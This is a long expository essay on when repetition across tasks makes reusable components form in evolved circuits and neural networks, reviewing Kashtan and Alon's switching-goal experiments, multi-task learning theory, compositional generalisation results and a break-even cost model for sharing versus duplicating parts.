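# How much repetition across environments it takes for reusable components to form

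## The claim and what counts as a reusable component

A reusable component is a part of a system that performs the same function for several different problems. Organisms, computer programs and artificial neural networks all have to handle many problems, and they can do so with reusable components or with separate machinery for each problem. Engineers build reusable components on purpose, whereas natural selection and neural network training keep whatever performs well, however it is organized. Some researchers in evolutionary biology and AI safety hold that these two processes produce reusable components only when the same structure recurs across many of the tasks or environments in which selection or training takes place. This claim is hard to test as it stands because people use both "reusable component" and "repetition" to mean several different things.

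The logic function (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W) is a small example with four inputs, each true or false. XOR ("exclusive or") gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. AND gives true when both are, and OR when at least one is. So the whole function is true when X differs from Y and Z differs from W, which happens for 4 of the 16 possible input combinations.

One circuit for this function has an XOR block for X and Y, an identical block for Z and W, and an AND gate that joins them. Another has four detectors, one for each input combination that should give true, and an OR gate that joins the detectors. Both circuits are correct on all 16 input combinations. But every detector in the second circuit uses all four variables, so no part of that circuit computes whether X and Y differ. Simulated evolution usually produces messier circuits that also lack such a part.

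Replacing the AND in the middle of the goal with OR gives a function that is true for 12 of the 16 inputs. The circuit with XOR blocks needs one new gate, while the circuit with detectors has eight more cases to cover.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Modularity is the degree to which a system's wiring divides it into parts with dense connections inside and few between them. Specialisation means that a part performs only one function, however it is wired. Reuse means that the same part serves several tasks, as the X–Y block does when the goal changes from AND to OR. Duplication means that the same design appears in several places. The two XOR blocks are duplicates. Each handles its own pair of inputs, and repairing one does not repair the other. To use a single block for both pairs, the circuit would have to feed it X and Y, store the answer, and then feed it Z and W.

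In *Principles of Modularity, Regularity, and Hierarchy for Scalable Systems*, Lipson attributed this old confusion to the notion of reuse and gave the counterexample of a car, which has one engine, one carburettor and one transmission. Each is a module because it does a localised job, even though the car uses it only once. Lipson's "functional modularity" is this localisation of function, which is closer to specialisation than to dense wiring. Lipson also pointed out a drawback of reuse. If two contexts depend on one part, any change to the part affects both, which is why a function that half a program calls is hard to modify. Selection can therefore favour separate copies even where one would do.

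Neural networks keep separate copies of the same operation, at least in simple tests. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to compute two sums, a+b and c+d, keeping the last two digits of each. Each sum had its own input and output units. After training, the researchers froze the weights (connection strengths) and searched for the subset that each sum needed. The subsets hardly overlapped. After they deleted every weight the first sum needed, a feedforward network still got the second sum right 94% of the time, and an LSTM, a type of network with memory that could have run one adder twice, got it right 100% of the time.

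In a companion test, the networks had to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs for both operations, and they did put the two operations partly into different weights. Csordás and colleagues therefore found specialisation without reuse. Sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the computation was the same. This is a problem for any simple version of the claim, because addition came up twice in every round of the first test and no shared adder formed.

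### Measuring modularity: Q and Qm

The usual measure of modularity, Q, comes from network science. Treat the system as a graph of nodes and links, and assign each node to a module. Q is the share of links that fall inside modules, minus the share that would fall there by chance if every node kept its number of links but the links went to random places. For a network with L links,

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ],

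where the sum runs over modules, l is the number of links inside a module and d is the number of link ends attached to its nodes.

Two triangles joined by a single link form a graph with six nodes and seven links. If each triangle is a module, six of the seven links are internal, a share of 0.857. Each triangle has 7 of the 14 link ends, so the share expected by chance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and Q is 0.857 − 0.5 = 0.357. If the two nodes at the ends of the joining link switch modules, only two links remain internal and Q falls to −0.214, even though the graph is the same. Q therefore depends on how the graph is divided as well as on the graph itself, and researchers normally search for the division with the highest Q and report that one.

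This search flatters random graphs, because some division of a random graph nearly always beats chance. There are 54 ways to wire the same six nodes while each keeps its number of links, and their best Q averages 0.185. The biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon therefore used a normalised score,

Qm = (Q − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand),

where Qrand is the average for random rewirings and Qmax is the highest value that Q could reach. For g modules of equal size Qmax is 1 − 1/g, so it is 0.5 here, and the two triangles get a Qm of about 0.55. A Qm of 0 means no more modular than chance. This makes it possible to compare networks of different sizes, which raw Q does not really allow.

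Neither score captures what most people care about. Treating a neural network as a graph requires choosing a rule for turning its weights into links, and no rule has a clear theoretical justification. Weights are also a poor proxy for the information that two parts exchange, because two strong connections can cancel each other out, and the connections of a neuron that never activates still enter the sum.

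Mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, can be high even between parts of a network that don't interact. Suppose a network counts ducks and shadows in photographs with two separate tracks of computation. Ducks cast many of the shadows, so the two tracks will have high mutual information although nothing passes between them. Forcing one part into states it would not normally take, and checking whether the other part responds, comes closer to measuring how much they interact, but doing this for every possible division of a large network would take far too much computation.

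In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) measured how modular a network's wiring can be without its modules specialising in function. They built a network from two halves of 100 neurons and showed each half a handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if the two were both odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each half needs only a single bit from the other to do this, so each could in principle specialise in its own digit. They varied how many of the 10,000 possible links in each direction existed, and tracked specialisation with three measures. On two of them, specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, against a maximum of 0.5, which means that fewer than 1% of the possible cross-links existed. The third rose earlier but stayed low until Q was around 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, about that of the two triangles, the halves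 could show little or no specialisation. This was one small network on one artificial task, so the exact thresholds may not carry over. Still, a fairly high Q in an evolved circuit is weak evidence that its modules do separate jobs, and no evidence that several tasks use them.

### What there is to count

"Environmental pressure" towards reusable parts also needs to be split into separate quantities. Suppose a simulated evolution runs for 10,000 generations and the goal alternates every 20 generations between the AND and OR versions of the function above. At least five quantities describe this regime, and an experimenter could change most of them independently.

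| Quantity | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contexts | Distinct tasks, goals or environments | 2 |
| Recurrence of a subproblem | Share of contexts that contain it | X XOR Y is in both |
| Rate of switching | Time spent on one context before the next | 20 generations |
| Variety of combinations | Share of the possible arrangements of subproblems that occur | 2 of 6 |
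| Total training | All selection or training, whatever the context | 10,000 generations |

The six possible arrangements come from three ways of pairing four inputs and two ways of joining the pairs. We could defensibly say that the structure in this example repeated twice, 500 times (once for each stretch under a goal) or 10,000 times, so saying that reusable parts need "many" repetitions means little without specifying what counts as one repetition.

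*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) includes a theorem that gives recurrence a precise role. An agent faces prediction tests drawn from separate blocks, and block i makes up a share pᵢ of all the tests. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its success rate falls short of the best possible rate, as a fraction of that best rate. The theorem limits how often the agent's memory can be identical for two histories when a test from block i calls for opposite answers. The limit is 2δ/(pᵢc), where c is larger when the tests are more clear-cut.

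Suppose the better answer is right at least 75% of the time, which makes c two thirds, and regret is 1%. For a block that makes up half the tests, the memory can confuse such histories in at most 6% of cases. For a block that makes up 2% of the tests, the formula gives 150%, which is no limit, so good average performance doesn't show what the agent remembers for rare problems.

Nayebi calls the result informational modularity, but the theorem covers only which distinctions the memory must keep, not how the memory is wired or whether any part of it is reused. An agent could store all the distinctions together without separating them into parts, or store some of them twice, and still satisfy the bound.

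Variety of combinations can also be measured. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biological Inspired Representations* (2024) deals with linear autoencoders, simple networks that re-encode data and then reconstruct it, under constraints taken from biology. The data vary along several underlying factors. Whether the best encoding gives each factor its own neurons depends roughly on whether the combinations of values that occur fill out a rectangle. With two factors, such as brightness and size, the data must include some things that are both very bright and very large, as well as examples from the other three corners of the rectangle. This is a much weaker requirement than independence, because the factors can still be correlated. "Modular" here again means something near specialisation. A handful of examples from a missing corner may therefore do more to make the encoding modular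 than a thousand extra examples from the middle of the range.

### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that reusable components form more often, or sooner, when subproblems recur across contexts than when they don't. A fair comparison between two training regimes can establish this. A stronger version is that components form whenever subproblems recur enough. The double-addition networks are evidence against the simplest form of this version, though a defender can reply that both sums belonged to one fixed task and that subproblems have to recur across contexts. A third version is that components form only when subproblems recur across contexts. It would be refuted by one system that forms reusable components under a single unchanging task that shares no subproblem with anything else. No number of successes under varied goals can establish it, because those experiments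 don't test whether components can also form without recurrence.

Much of the discussion in AI safety starts from a statement that combines the last two versions. *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), John Wentworth's summary of a chapter from a systems biology textbook by Alon, begins with the puzzle that organisms are highly modular, yet circuits designed by simulated evolution are usually a mess. Kashtan and Alon had obtained modular circuits by switching between related goals during the simulation. This method is called modularly varying goals. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) defines it as change in which each new goal shares its subproblems with earlier ones.

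Wentworth took the theory to predict that systems become modular when their subgoals vary a lot and a non-modular mess when their subgoals stay the same. For example, bacteria that must follow different chemicals in different conditions have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. By contrast, the requirements on the ribosome, which assembles proteins, hardly vary, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. Wentworth called this evidence qualitative and had seen no quantitative evidence on whether the theory fits real evolution.

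The ribosome builds practically every protein in the cell, which makes it about as reusable as a component can be, but its internal structure is not very modular. Its requirements are static because making so many different proteins requires the same operation. This supports Wentworth's prediction about how static goals affect the formation of modules. It also suggests that a reusable component can serve thousands of purposes without being neatly divided inside.

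### From biology to the goals of agents

The question entered agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how their goals and beliefs fit together, through Wentworth's search for selection theorems. The LessWrong forum entry *Selection Theorems* describes these as results about which kinds of agent a broad class of environments will select for. Wentworth asked in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (johnswentworth, 2021) whether evolved agents have separate internal modules for their model of the world, their goals and their search for plans. Wentworth guessed that large agents in sufficiently complex environments do. The evolution of modularity seemed a promising route to a proof because there were already experiments on it, though Wentworth knew of no general theorem.

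A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, took this up with Wentworth as mentor, and the work continued after the camp with outside funding (CallumMcDougall, 2022, *Selection Theorems*). The team's first attempt to reproduce the Kashtan and Alon effect in neural networks failed. The project's larger question was whether the goals inside an agent are separate modules. If they are, someone might locate the goal module in a weak and well-understood system, freeze it, and let the rest grow more capable. The team highly doubted that this would work as described, but offered it to show why the subject matters.

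Besides a high Q, the scheme would need specialisation, meaning that the frozen part holds the goal and little else, and reuse, meaning that the agent uses that same part in every context. If training instead produced several copies of the goal in different places, as it produced two adders in the networks that learned two sums, freezing one copy would leave the others free to change.

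## Theory of when sharing a part beats duplicating it

The networks that computed two sums ended training with two adders, though one might have been enough. Whether the second adder was wasteful depends on the resources needed to build a part, connect it to several problems and use it. A formula that includes these three quantities gives a rough estimate of how many contexts are needed before sharing a part takes fewer resources than duplicating it.

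### A break-even count

Suppose that the same subproblem comes up in k contexts. A system can build one general part at a cost of c, plus an interface at a cost of h through which different contexts pass it their inputs and collect its answers. Each context then adds a cost of p for calling the part. Alternatively, the system can build a specialised substitute for each context at a cost of s apiece. Sharing costs c + h + pk in total and duplicating costs sk. If s is larger than p, sharing is cheaper when

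k > (c + h)/(s − p).

If c = 10, h = 30, p = 2 and s = 10, the threshold is 40/8 = 5. At five contexts both arrangements total 50, and at six sharing totals 52 and duplicating 60. A part built for one context can leave out much of what a general part needs, so a specialised substitute might have an s of only 5. The threshold then rises to 40/3, or about 13.3, and sharing needs 14 contexts to come out ahead (68 against 70). If s is at most p, sharing never comes out ahead, because it starts 40 higher and each new context adds at least as much to its total as to the total for duplicating.

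The numbers are invented and the formula is only an illustration, but it shows why no single number of repetitions can hold for all systems. The interface makes up three quarters of the initial 40, and without it, two contexts would be enough in the first example. In the case of the two adders, suppose a second adder uses as many resources as a general one. Sharing is then better only if the interface and two calls together use fewer resources than one more adder. This condition is hard to meet when the two sums have separate inputs and outputs.

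The k in the formula counts distinct contexts, so repeating a familiar context doesn't make sharing more favorable. Frequency of use would matter only if each use consumed a resource, such as energy.

The formula also assumes some pressure to save resources. If selection or training rewards only correct answers, two arrangements that give the same answers score the same, even if one uses more resources. The pressure could come from the energy an organism spends on growing and running its parts, from a penalty on large weights, or from a shortage of neurons. Without it, optimizing for performance may even break up modular parts. *Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization*, a forum post, quotes a systems biology textbook as saying that there are usually many possible connections that break modularity and raise fitness, so evolution soon turns even a modular solution into a non-modular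 one.

The post also argues that interchangeable parts are best when parts fail often, and that when parts never fail, it is best to specialise them until the borders between them disappear. When parts can fail, sharing one has a drawback, since its failure affects every context at once. This acts like a higher p in the formula, and so does the drawback Lipson points out, that any change to a shared part affects all its users. The same arithmetic and the same assumption about economy underlie an argument that varied training favours general planning because one planner is more compact than a store of separate plans.

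### Learning features that several tasks share

In machine learning, training examples are often the scarce resource. A shared representation corresponds to the general part. It is a set of features computed from the inputs in the same way for several tasks, with a simple rule for each task applied to those features.

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) models a learner that faces an environment of related tasks, meaning a probability distribution over tasks. The learner draws T tasks at random, sees n examples of each, and looks for one set of features that allows good solutions to all of them. In handwriting recognition, for example, undoing small rotations, shifts and changes of size helps with every character. For features computed by a neural network, the n required for each task grows as a + b/T, where a is the number of examples a task would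 need if the learner already knew the right features, and b measures how complex the choice of features is. If a = 10 and b = 1,000, and we ignore constants, a single task needs 1,010 examples, ten tasks need 110 each, and a hundred tasks need 20 each.

This has the same form as the cost of sharing per context, p + (c + h)/k, but savings begin with the second task because the model does not include an interface. Baxter's learner has to use one set of features for all tasks, so the model assumes sharing and calculates its benefit.

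Features that also work for new tasks are harder to get, because a learner that sees one task will probably pick up features specific to it. For a guarantee about new tasks, Baxter's bound on the number of training tasks grows in proportion to b, with very large constants. If the average error on new tasks may exceed that on the training tasks by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the general theorem guarantees this only with more than 53,000 tasks, even in the simplest case, though fewer may be enough. Baxter also describes an experiment with Bartlett in which a similarity measure learned from 400 Japanese characters worked for 2,600 others. Experiments that count tasks are a better guide to how many are needed than bounds of this kind, which are useful for showing what that number depends on.

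Many examples of a few tasks cannot always replace many tasks. In 2016 Maurer and colleagues proved a bound on the error on a new task that shrinks as 1/√T + 1/√m, where T is the number of training tasks and m is the number of examples of the new task. With 100 training tasks the first term is 0.1, and halving it takes 400 tasks, however many examples each task has. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* that nobody can improve on this if the only assumption is that tasks are random draws from a distribution, because 1/√T is the rate at which a sample of tasks reveals that distribution.

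Du and colleagues escaped the limit by assuming more about how the training tasks relate to the new one. In their simplest case the features are weighted sums of the inputs, and each task's answer is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. Their bound on the error is

E ≲ σ² [ r·d·log(κn)/(γnT) + (r + log(1/δ))/m ],

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor" and the symbols have these meanings:

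| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | Extra error on a new task compared with the best possible predictor, averaged over new tasks |
| σ² | Variance of the noise in the answers |
| d | Number of input variables |
| r | Number of shared features |
| T | Number of training tasks |
| n | Examples of each training task |
| m | Examples of the new task |
| κ | Largest variance of the inputs in any direction in any training task, divided by the smallest |
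| γ | How fully the inputs of the training tasks cover the directions in which the new task's inputs vary |
| δ | Probability that the bound fails |

The first term is the error from learning the features, and all nT training examples help to reduce it. The second is the error from learning the new task's own rule, which involves only r unknown numbers instead of d. Suppose there are 1,000 input variables, 10 shared features, and 50 training tasks with 20,000 examples each. With κ and γ equal to 1, δ at 0.05, and 100 examples of the new task, the two terms add up to about 0.23. A learner starting from scratch would need more than 4,000 examples of the new task to reach the same error, if the hidden constants are similar.

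The theorem requires at least twice as many training tasks as shared features, and n well above d. Each training task therefore has enough data to be learned alone, so the saving applies only to the new task.

Another condition, the one most directly related to recurrence, is that the training tasks must use all r shared features, and all combinations of them, to a similar extent. Suppose the inputs are photographs of fruit and the two shared features are size and ripeness. If every training task depends on size alone, a representation with ripeness as its second feature fits the data no better than one with a meaningless second feature. Adding more tasks about size will not change this, and a new task about ripeness then gets no help from the old ones.

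*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) measures this coverage with a number ν, and the part of its error bound that comes from learning the features is divided by ν. For tasks like these, ν is roughly the average squared weight that the tasks place on the combination of features they use least. If half the tasks depend only on size and half only on ripeness, ν is 0.5. Suppose instead that the tasks are near-copies of each other, all with a weight of 1 on size, and with a weight on ripeness of 0.1 in half of them and −0.1 in the rest. Then ν is 0.01, and that part of the bound is 50 times larger. Because it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, offsetting the increase takes 2,500 times as many examples of each task. Adding more near-copies is not enough, because some of the error depends only on the number of examples per task.

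Du and colleagues found a similar benefit when they replaced the cap on the number of shared features with a penalty on the size of the weights, so an ordinary training penalty can also encourage economy. But in all of these results, every task uses the same representation by design.

### Which combinations of modules have to appear

In the fruit example, each task could use the shared features separately. Often, though, a task combines several parts, and the learner sees only the combined result. *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) works out which combinations must appear in training before a learner can recover the parts.

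A teacher network has M modules, each a set of weights. For each task, the teacher adds scaled copies of a few modules' weights, such as 0.6 times module 1 plus 0.7 times module 2, and the resulting network produces the correct outputs. A student network of the same design receives the inputs and outputs, but not which modules produced them. With six modules and two used per task, coverage matters as follows.

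| Pairs of modules in training | Every module appears | All pairs linked | New task with modules 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+2, 2+3, 4+5 | No, 6 is missing | No | No basis for solving it |
| 1+2, 2+3, 4+5, 5+6 | Yes | No | Student fails |
| 1+2, 2+3, 3+4, 4+5, 5+6 | Yes | Yes | Student succeeds |

The failure in the second row is surprising because the student has trained on every module. It fails because reordering a network's hidden neurons, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. The student can therefore learn modules 1 to 3 with its neurons in one order and modules 4 to 6 with its neurons in another. It still solves every training task, because no task mixes the two groups. But when a new task adds module 1 to module 6, weights that belong to different neurons are added together. Training on the pair 3+4 prevents this by forcing both groups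 into the same order.

If every module appears in training and a chain of shared modules links all the training combinations, a student that fits the training tasks perfectly also solves every other combination. The theorem assumes unlimited examples of each task, but three tasks per pair of modules are enough, provided they use the modules in different proportions. The six modules can be linked with five pairs, and so 15 tasks. A hundred modules would need 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs, and so 297 tasks.

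The opposite extreme is training on one module at a time. Each module may recur in thousands of tasks, but no task combines it with another, and Schug and colleagues found that networks trained this way did poorly on new combinations. They also trained networks to predict the value of actions for an agent that collects coloured objects and whose colour preferences are made up of several hidden parts. When these parts were combined only within separate clusters, error on new combinations rose, although training included about as many combinations as before. So which parts appear together can affect performance on new combinations even when the amount of repetition stays about the same.

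Recovering the modules here means only that the student's modules are guaranteed to be mixtures of the teacher's, from which the right combinations can be formed. For example, the student's first module might be the sum of the teacher's first two. The student can solve every task without having a single part that corresponds to the teacher's first module, so the result is more about reusable function than about reusable components in the sense of separate parts.

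The theorem also requires that the student have no more modules or hidden neurons than the teacher. A student with more modules than there are training tasks could use a separate module for each task without learning what the tasks have in common. In the experiments, a small surplus helped training. Beyond about eight times the teacher's hidden neurons and twice its modules, recovery got worse when tasks switched modules on or off, and a penalty on large weights didn't fix it. When tasks mixed modules in continuously varying proportions, the surplus did no harm.

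Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, extended the linking condition to learners of any design. If the training combinations are not linked, different teachers can produce exactly the same training data, so no learner can tell them apart. In contrast to the earlier results on size, they found that larger ordinary networks, with no built-in modules, consistently did better on new combinations when given enough data. I read the limit on surplus capacity as specific to Schug and colleagues' student rather than as a general rule.

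Redhardt and colleagues also compared how large a network each kind of solution needs. Sixteen modules taken three at a time make 560 combinations, and each module appears in 105 of them. A network that memorises has to store every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of modules per task. They proved that a network which composes the modules needs a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. This is the break-even count with very large k. The break-even count also fits their results when some modules were more common than others. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few rare ones lowered performance on new combinations. Their explanation is that a network can memorise a rare module's few appearances with a small, fixed amount of capacity.

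*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) applies similar ideas to reasoning in language models. It considers whether training can recover individual skills and the rules for passing results between them, and separately whether these recombine correctly. A skill that training has isolated works wherever its inputs are available, while a template for a whole chain of reasoning stays tied to the context in which the model learned it.

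### The joint range of task variables

Coverage also affects whether each neuron encodes a single variable. The rectangle condition comes from an energy calculation in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's model, a neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant baseline. Activity can't be negative, so the baseline must be high enough to offset the lowest weighted sum in the data. The best encoding keeps squared activity and squared weights low while preserving all the information.

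If two uncorrelated variables each run from −1 to 1, two neurons that carry one variable each need a baseline of 1, and the squares of their baselines add up to 2. A mixed neuron that carries the sum of both variables needs a baseline of 2 if the data include a case where both are at −1. Its square is 4, so separate neurons have the lower total. If the variables are never both near −1 and their sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron's baseline is 1.2 and its square is 1.44, so mixing has the lower total. The two totals are equal when the lowest sum is −√2, about −1.41.

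The other corners matter in the same way for neurons that carry other mixtures, such as the difference between the variables. For these two variables, separate neurons are the best encoding exactly when a rubber band stretched around all the data points would enclose a circle of radius 1. Four examples at the corners of the square meet this condition, but a million examples inside a diamond with its tips at −1 and 1 on each axis do not, even though each variable still covers its full range. Correlations between the variables turn the circle into an ellipse. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing one point switched the best encoding from separate to mixed neurons.

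The same tendency appeared in nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. One network saw images with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. Removing the corners of the joint range made neurons mix the two variables, but removing the diagonal, a more drastic change to the data, did not. The result again depended on a pressure toward economy, since the network did not separate the variables in the first place without the energy penalties and the ban on negative activity.

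In Schug and colleagues' theory, a chain of pairs is enough because the student network already has a modular design, though even then it may recover only mixtures of the modules. The networks in Dorrell and colleagues' theory have no built-in division into modules and need data from the extremes of the variables' joint range for each neuron to represent a single variable.

### Whether training finds the cheaper solution

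None of this shows that a given training process will find the lower-cost solution. In the first break-even example, suppose a system has specialised parts for five contexts, at a total cost of 50, when a sixth context arrives. Adding another specialised part raises the total to 60, while adding a general part with its interface and one call raises it to 92. Replacing the old parts one by one then lowers the total to 84, 76, 68, 60 and 52, so it falls below 60 only with the last replacement. A process that considers only the immediate total would add the specialised part, and would do the same at the hundredth context. Kashtan and colleagues' solvable model is unusual because it follows the path of evolution under changing goals as well as its end point.

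Most of the learning theory does not explain how a learner reaches a solution that shares parts. Baxter set aside whether a learner could carry out the search. Schug and colleagues could not guarantee that gradient-based training, which improves a network by small adjustments to its weights, reaches the modular solution even when that solution is the best one. Redhardt and colleagues leave open when such training must find the compositional solution, though they cite evidence that it often favours simple solutions.

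Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, identified specific ways in which training can miss a general rule. They analysed kernel models, which approximate very wide networks. In these models, the features stay fixed and training adjusts only the final layer. The inputs were already cleanly divided into components. Given a new pair of components, such a model can only add together one value for each. This is enough for addition, but not for inferring that A and C belong together because A goes with B and B goes with C, even when the model fits all its training pairs.

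A model that adds a value for each member of a pair can still be partly wrong on new pairs. For each pair in training, it also has a third value specific to that pair, which stores some of the answer. A new pair has no such value, so the model's answer is off. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak, and they found that their theory captured the behaviour of several kinds of deep network on additive tasks. Giving a network separate modules in advance does not reliably fix this, because they note that such networks often fail to specialise when all their parts train together.

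Du and colleagues cite earlier proofs that gradient descent from a random start reaches the best solution for linear features with a penalty on the weights. They also cite a comparable result for nonlinear two-layer networks, but it may require exponentially many neurons. In both cases the tasks share a layer from the outset, so the proofs cover what that layer learns to compute, but not whether training would produce a shared layer in a network that began without one.

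## Evolving circuits under goals that keep changing

The claim that reusable components depend on repetition goes back largely to one set of computer experiments, published by Kashtan and Alon in 2005 as *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*. Wentworth's summary and the AI Safety Camp project both started from these experiments. They also address whether small changes and selection ever arrive at a solution with shared parts, which learning theory mostly leaves open.

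### Circuits made of one kind of gate

Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits to compute two functions, (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W) and (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W). They built every circuit from NAND gates, which output false only when both inputs are true and can be combined to compute any logic function. Each genome was a string of bits that listed where each gate got its inputs. Nothing in the genome or the scoring referred to modules. A gate could take input from gates further along, so loops were possible.

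The genomes evolved under a genetic algorithm, which starts with random genomes and in each generation copies the better ones more often, then makes random mutations. A circuit's fitness was the fraction of the 16 input combinations for which it gave the right answer. Circuits lost 0.2 of fitness for each gate above a set number, slightly more than the 0.19 they lost for getting three of the 16 combinations wrong.

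In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) reused this design with up to 12 gates, a genome of 104 bits and a population of 5,000. A genome's chance of reproducing rose exponentially with its fitness, half the selected pairs exchanged genetic material, and each genome averaged 0.7 mutations per generation.

Kashtan and Alon kept the goal fixed in 50 runs. In another 50 runs, they switched it between the AND and OR versions every 20 generations.

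| | Fixed goal | Switching goals |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that produced a perfect circuit | 36 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Time to a perfect circuit | About 9,000 generations | About 1,400 generations |
| Modularity (Qm, where 0 is chance) | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Gates in the circuit | 10 | 11 |

The circuits that evolved under switching goals had three modules. One computed X XOR Y, another computed Z XOR W, and a third combined their outputs. When the goal switched, mutations changed a few links around the third module, while the XOR modules stayed the same.

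The AND and OR versions of the goal disagree on 8 of the 16 input combinations, so a circuit that is perfect for one has a fitness of only 0.5 after a switch to the other. Under OR, even a circuit that always outputs true would score higher, at 0.75. Yet the population had a perfect circuit again within about five generations of a switch.

A standard XOR takes four NAND gates, an AND takes two and an OR takes three. A circuit with an XOR block for each pair of inputs takes 10 gates for the AND version and 11 for the OR version. The circuits evolved under the fixed AND goal also had 10 gates, so a modular circuit of the same size was possible, but evolution usually produced a non-modular one. Kashtan and colleagues explain that non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually better optimised.

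So the XOR blocks evolved because they keep the next solution only a few mutations away when the goal changes. Saving resources, the advantage in the break-even formula, was not the reason.

### The retina experiment and the controls

Neural networks gave a similar but weaker result. Kashtan and Alon evolved small four-layer networks that received a picture four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns in the left or right half counted as objects. The goal alternated between reporting whether both halves contained an object and reporting whether at least one did. Qm reached 0.35, compared with 0.15 under a fixed goal. The population size was 600. Networks evolved in separate groups called "islands", and every 10 generations copies of each island's 50 best networks replaced eliminated networks on the other islands.

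They also evolved a larger circuit under four goals that shared their subgoals, and modules formed there too.

To test whether any change of goal would produce modules, Kashtan and Alon switched between random goals with no subgoals in common, and no modules formed. In another control, they held the goal constant for a circuit that had become modular, and it lost its modularity within tens of generations.

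This loss took far fewer generations than the 1,400 needed to reach a perfect circuit, but its speed probably depends on the penalty for size. In a similar test, Parter and colleagues measured how readily mutations produced useful new functions. This ability also faded within a few tens of generations once the goal stopped changing, provided there was at least a slight pressure to keep circuits small. The penalty in their test began at the eleventh gate, which a block design needs for OR but not for AND.

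### Two goals and about 70 stretches

If the goal changes every 20 generations, 1,400 generations contain about 70 stretches, 35 under each goal. With a population of 5,000, as in the 2008 version, that would be seven million circuit evaluations. These figures are for reaching a perfect circuit. An XOR module may have formed well before then, so a module may need far fewer than 70 switches.

Two goals, the fewest possible when goals change, were enough for reusable components to form. A system can therefore need many repetitions without needing many different contexts.

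The fixed-goal runs show that repetition alone was not enough either. Their circuits needed the answer to X XOR Y in every generation, typically for thousands of generations, yet Qm was still 0.12. With switching goals, the same subproblem produced a module in a fraction of the time because it appeared in two different combinations. This is good evidence for the weak version of the claim, that recurrence across contexts makes reusable components more likely. The runs with random goals show that the contexts must also have something in common. But the fixed-goal runs used only one kind of circuit, so they don't establish that fixed goals never produce modules.

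### A model with an exact solution

The 2009 model was an attempt to understand why switching works. It replaces the circuit with a matrix A, a square table of numbers that turns a list of N inputs, v, into a list of N outputs, u = Av. A goal consists of k input lists and the output that each should give. If the inputs form the columns of a matrix V and the desired outputs the columns of U, the fitness of A is

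F(A) = F₀ − ε Σ aᵢⱼ² − |AV − U|².

F₀ is the highest possible benefit. The last term is the squared distance between the actual and desired outputs. The middle term represents the resources needed to build and maintain the system, which grow with the square of each element aᵢⱼ. ε is small, on the assumption that correct outputs matter much more than saving resources.

Evolution in the model climbs straight uphill, with each element changing at a rate proportional to the slope of the fitness function:

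daᵢⱼ/dt = r ∂F/∂aᵢⱼ.

The constant r depends on how often mutations arise and spread, and it equals 1 in a suitable unit of time. A matrix is modular if its non-zero elements form blocks, so that each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs.

The smallest example has two inputs and two outputs. Goal 1 is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), and goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). One modular matrix satisfies both goals by copying each input to its own output. Only the top row of the matrix, (a, b), affects the first output. Goal 1 requires a + b = 1 and goal 2 requires a − b = 1. The lines described by these equations cross at (1, 0), which is the top row of the modular matrix.

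Under goal 1 alone, every point on the line a + b = 1 gives the right output, so evolution favors the point with the lowest penalty. The modular row (1, 0) has a penalty of ε, while the row (½, ½) has a penalty of ε/2. Evolution under a constant goal therefore ends up close to (½, ½), at a = b = 1/(2 + ε). Each output then depends on both inputs, so the matrix is not modular.

Getting there takes a long time. Under goal 1, the equations for the sum and the difference of the two elements are

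d(a + b)/dt = 4 − 2(2 + ε)(a + b)

d(a − b)/dt = −2ε(a − b).

If ε = 0.01, the sum approaches its final value at a rate of 4.02 and the difference shrinks at a rate of 0.02, about 200 times more slowly. The row moves quickly to the line and then slowly along it, and the slow movement takes time on the order of 1/ε.

Under goal 2, the sum and the difference swap roles. Suppose the row starts at (0, 0) and each goal lasts for two units of time. Goal 1 brings the row close to (½, ½). Goal 2 then raises the difference to about 1 while the sum has barely begun to fall. This brings the row to (0.98, −0.02), so the matrix is almost exactly modular after a single switch.

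That is the most favourable case, because the two lines cross at right angles. If we ignore the small cost term and assume each stretch lasts long enough for the row to reach the current line, every switch multiplies the distance to the crossing point by the cosine of the angle between the lines. At 45 degrees, the distance falls below 1% of its value on the first line after 14 switches. At 10 degrees, where the two goals are nearly the same, this takes about 300. The number of repetitions needed in this model therefore depends heavily on how different the contexts are.

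### How fast the goals should switch

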